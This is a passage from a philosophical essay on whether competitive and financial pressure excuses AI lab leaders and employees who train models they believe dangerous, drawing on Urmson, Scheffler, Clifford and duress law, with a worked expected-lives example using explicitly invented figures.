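A founder might also say that giving up his life's work for strangers would be heroic, and that nobody has a right to demand heroism. The philosopher J. O. Urmson gave the best-known account of such acts in "Saints and Heroes" (1958). Moral theories had usually divided acts into duties, wrongs and things a person may do or not as he likes, but Urmson thought some acts fit none of these categories. A soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades does something of great moral value. Yet nobody could have said he failed in his duty if he had stayed where he was, and no officer could properly have ordered him to sacrifice himself.

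Urmson thought a moral code had to be one that ordinary people could keep. If it demanded too much, they would take its other demands less seriously. The Code's drafters had a similar reason for not making heroism the legal minimum.

But Urmson also recognised people who are heroic in doing their duty. A doctor who volunteers to work in a distant city during a plague goes beyond his duty, while a terrified doctor who stays with his existing patients there is doing his duty, even though most people in his place might run away. So a founder can't show that an act goes beyond duty just by showing that it would take unusual courage.

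A lab's founder also differs from Urmson's soldier, who did not create the danger. If the soldier had carelessly pulled the pin himself, we would think very differently about who should lie on the grenade. A founder who cancels a dangerous training run is declining to endanger people with his own model, rather than rescuing them from someone else's.

Later philosophers have tried to say how much cost a duty can impose. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that we must prevent very bad things whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. On that view, hardly any financial loss would release a founder from preventing a catastrophe. Samuel Scheffler proposed a more lenient rule in 1982, which lets a person give his own interests extra weight. Someone may decline to help if

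the benefit to others ≤ M × the cost to himself

where M is the extra weight. If M is 100, he need not suffer a loss of 1 to give other people a benefit of 90, but he must do so to give them 110. Scheffler did not fix a value for M.

Shelly Kagan objected that a rule letting people give extra weight to their own interests would also let them harm others for their own benefit. If the extra weight were large enough, the rule would apparently permit a man to kill a rich uncle for the inheritance. The usual response is to treat harming people more strictly than failing to help them. You need not lose a leg to save a stranger from drowning, but you may not push a stranger into the river to save your leg. If training a dangerous model is more like pushing the stranger, a sacrifice large enough to release a founder from a duty to rescue does not permit him to train it.

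Some things a founder could do would still go beyond his duty. He might spend his whole fortune trying to persuade other labs to stop, or stay for years in a job he hates because he is the only careful person there. We could admire him for either, but we shouldn't blame him if he only stopped training dangerous models and quit.

### Leaders who do not think they are yielding

The argument applies only to a leader who thinks he is doing wrong and gives way to pressure. A leader who believes that the risk is very small, or that the world is safer with his lab in the lead, is not asking for an excuse, so saying that he lacks one does not criticize him.

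A lab leader can be at fault for how he came to a belief, even if he holds it sincerely. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about the ship, but repairs would be expensive. He tells himself that it has survived many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that he should not suspect honest shipbuilders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to believe what he did on the evidence before him. Clifford would have judged him just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

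Pressure can also change a person's beliefs before it tests his will. A leader who finds it painful to build something dangerous can stop building it, or he can come to think it isn't so dangerous. In Milgram's experiments, the volunteers who doubted that the shocks were real gave stronger ones, and some may have found the doubt convenient. A leader who changes his mind in this way has yielded to pressure without deciding to. Firmness includes the ability to keep an unwelcome belief when everyone around would be happier without it.

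Outsiders can't read a leader's mind, but they can look at how he formed his view of the danger. A drop in his estimate is suspicious if his shares rose over the same period and the evidence stayed the same. Consulting people who had nothing to gain from the answer is reassuring, as is writing down beforehand what would change his mind. Critics should be careful about inferring weakness from a low estimate, because experts with no stake in any lab also disagree widely about the danger. A leader who has examined the evidence honestly and thinks the risk is small does not lack firmness, even if he is mistaken.

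### A worked example

The figures in this example are all invented, apart from the world's population. Suppose that a founder could refuse to train a model, and that refusing would cut the chance of everybody dying by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 expected lives:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

The number of expected lives saved is an average over the possible outcomes. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the founder's refusal would make no difference, and in the remaining case it would save everyone. Even if there were a 99 per cent chance that another lab would undo his refusal by training the same model, refusing would still save 8,000 expected lives.

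Two of the lab leader's employees could also refuse to work on the model. A senior researcher with most of her wealth in the lab's shares would have a hundredth of his effect, and a junior engineer on a work visa a ten-thousandth.

| | Founder | Senior researcher | Junior engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 8,000 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Money lost | $3 billion | $1.2 million | $150,000 |
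| Money left | $1 billion | $300,000 | $40,000 |
| Other losses | Control of the company | Her job | Her job and perhaps her right to stay |
| Money lost per expected life | $375,000 | $15,000 | $187,500 |

Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, the founder's refusal would be worth $80 billion, or about 27 times what it would cost him. Under Scheffler's rule for helping others, he could choose not to refuse only if he may weigh his own losses at least 27 times as heavily as other people's. The refusal would be worth less than it cost him only if the chance that it lasted fell below about one in 2,700.

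So even a leader who is very likely to be replaced can have a strong reason to refuse. But the result depends entirely on the initial guess about how his refusal would change the danger. If refusing would hand the lead to a careless rival and raise the danger by 0.01 percentage points, the same calculation would give an expected 800,000 more deaths. This method can also be used to justify almost any demand. With eight billion people at stake, someone who claims to reduce the danger by one in a billion is claiming to save eight expected lives, and nobody could check whether he is right. A demand for a large sacrifice therefore needs some evidence for the probability as well as a large number of lives at stake.

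The arithmetic is a poor guide to blame even if the guesses are right. The founder would lose the most money per expected life, so by that measure he has the weakest reason of the three to refuse. Yet he also has the weakest excuse for carrying on, because he would still have a billion dollars and he decides what the lab trains. The engineer would lose far less money, but she might have to leave the country with $40,000 in savings. Most people would forgive her for staying in her job and would find it much harder to forgive the founder. The researcher falls between them, because she would lose most of what she owns but would have a financial cushion and could probably find other work.

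Blame also should not depend so heavily on what other people are doing. Imagine two founders who are equally frightened of losing their companies and train equally dangerous models. One has a single cautious rival, and the other has five reckless ones. The first founder has the stronger reason to refuse, because his refusal would save many more expected lives, but the second is no braver. Neither has killed thousands of people by going ahead, though a careless reading of the table might suggest it. Like Williams's George, each is responsible first of all for his own actions, and by training his model he imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

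### Partial excuse

A leader without a complete excuse might still deserve less blame because of the pressure. Criminal courts often shorten the sentence when duress is incomplete, as the tribunal eventually did for Erdemović.

American federal judges used to have written guidance about this. The version published by the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013) told them to consider how reasonable the defendant's actions were and whether they were proportionate to the coercion. The coercion ordinarily had to involve a threat of physical injury, substantial property damage or something similar, and to come from somebody's unlawful act or a natural emergency. The guidance expressly excluded "personal financial difficulties and economic pressures upon a trade or business". The commission deleted it in November 2025, along with many similar provisions. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of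 Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) says that the deletion was not meant to change the outcome of cases and that judges may still consider the same facts.

If moral judgment followed that guidance, competition would not even reduce a lab leader's blame. The British judge Lord Simon, whom McDonald and Vohrah quote, was more generous. He opposed a general defence of duress but wanted sentences flexible enough to allow for many kinds of pressure, such as a threat of financial ruin to a man's son or a threat to a couple's savings.

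Lord Simon's view fits moral judgment better. Suppose two factory owners skip the same safety check, one to avoid bankruptcy and the other to buy a second yacht. Both behaved badly, but the second behaved worse. A court may have good reason to ignore the difference, since so many defendants could claim to need money, but someone making a moral judgment can take it into account.

The reduction in blame should depend on what the person stood to lose and how far he had brought the pressure on himself. The junior engineer in the worked example would deserve a large reduction, and perhaps a complete excuse if her own work adds very little to the danger. The senior researcher would deserve less. The founder would deserve very little for the threat of losing money, and not much more for the threat of losing control of his company, because he accepted that risk when he took on investors and competitors.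 Real exhaustion or illness would justify a larger reduction for any of them. But even a large reduction can leave a great deal of blame when the possible harm is catastrophic.

Cassese objected that a lighter sentence was not enough for a man like Erdemović, because convicting him at all implies that he should have behaved differently. Cassese thought that judgment might be unjust when the man could have saved nobody by dying. It is not unjust when applied to a founder who would still have had a billion dollars if he had refused. A critic can blame the founder somewhat less because he was under pressure and still say that he should have refused.

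What a person does after giving way to pressure also affects how far we believe him. Cassese suggested that a court should ask whether the accused had confessed at the earliest opportunity, since silence might mean that he had been willing all along. Similarly, a lab leader can say at the time that he is going faster than he thinks is safe, and explain who or what is pushing him. If he first mentions the pressure after something has gone wrong, we have less reason to believe him.

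### What we may ask of leaders who cannot stop alone

An excuse covers only the failure to do what the pressure made too hard. Toscano might have an excuse for writing the false report, but the gangster's threat would not have excused him for sending false bills to his other patients. Similarly, even if it is too much to ask a lab leader to stop alone for two years, he needs a separate excuse for each less demanding step he fails to take.

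Telling the truth about the danger requires the least sacrifice. It may worry investors, but leaders have already published warnings of extinction and kept raising money. A leader can also ask the government for rules that would bind both him and his rivals. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that companies may support such rules because common limits ease the pressure to sacrifice safety. A leader who calls for regulation may therefore be acting partly out of self-interest, which makes the call easier to demand and less of a sign of courage.

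He could also make a conditional pledge, for example to stop training more capable models once four named rivals have done the same, provided that inspectors can check all five companies. If he says he continues only because they do, he has no good reason to refuse. He could fairly worry that one of them would cheat, but then he should say what inspection would satisfy him. A promise to slow down "if others do" is much weaker, because he can always say that the others have not slowed down enough.

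Choosing to make a sacrifice that nobody could demand can create further duties. In a 2017 puzzle by the philosopher Joe Horton, a building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can save them only by letting it crush his arms, so he may walk on. But if he accepts the injury and could save both children as easily as one, it would be wrong to save only one. A chief executive who has already decided to pause work for a month is in a similar position. If he could use the month to let outside experts test the lab's safeguards with little extra sacrifice, he should do so, even if nobody could have demanded the pause.

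These smaller acts do not make up for training a dangerous model. A leader who publishes an honest warning and then goes ahead deserves credit for the warning and blame for the training. Having given the warning, he may even feel freer to go ahead. But a warning can help a government to act, and a firm conditional pledge can make it safer for the next lab to stop. If either makes stopping easier, he will find it harder to claim later that stopping is too much to ask.
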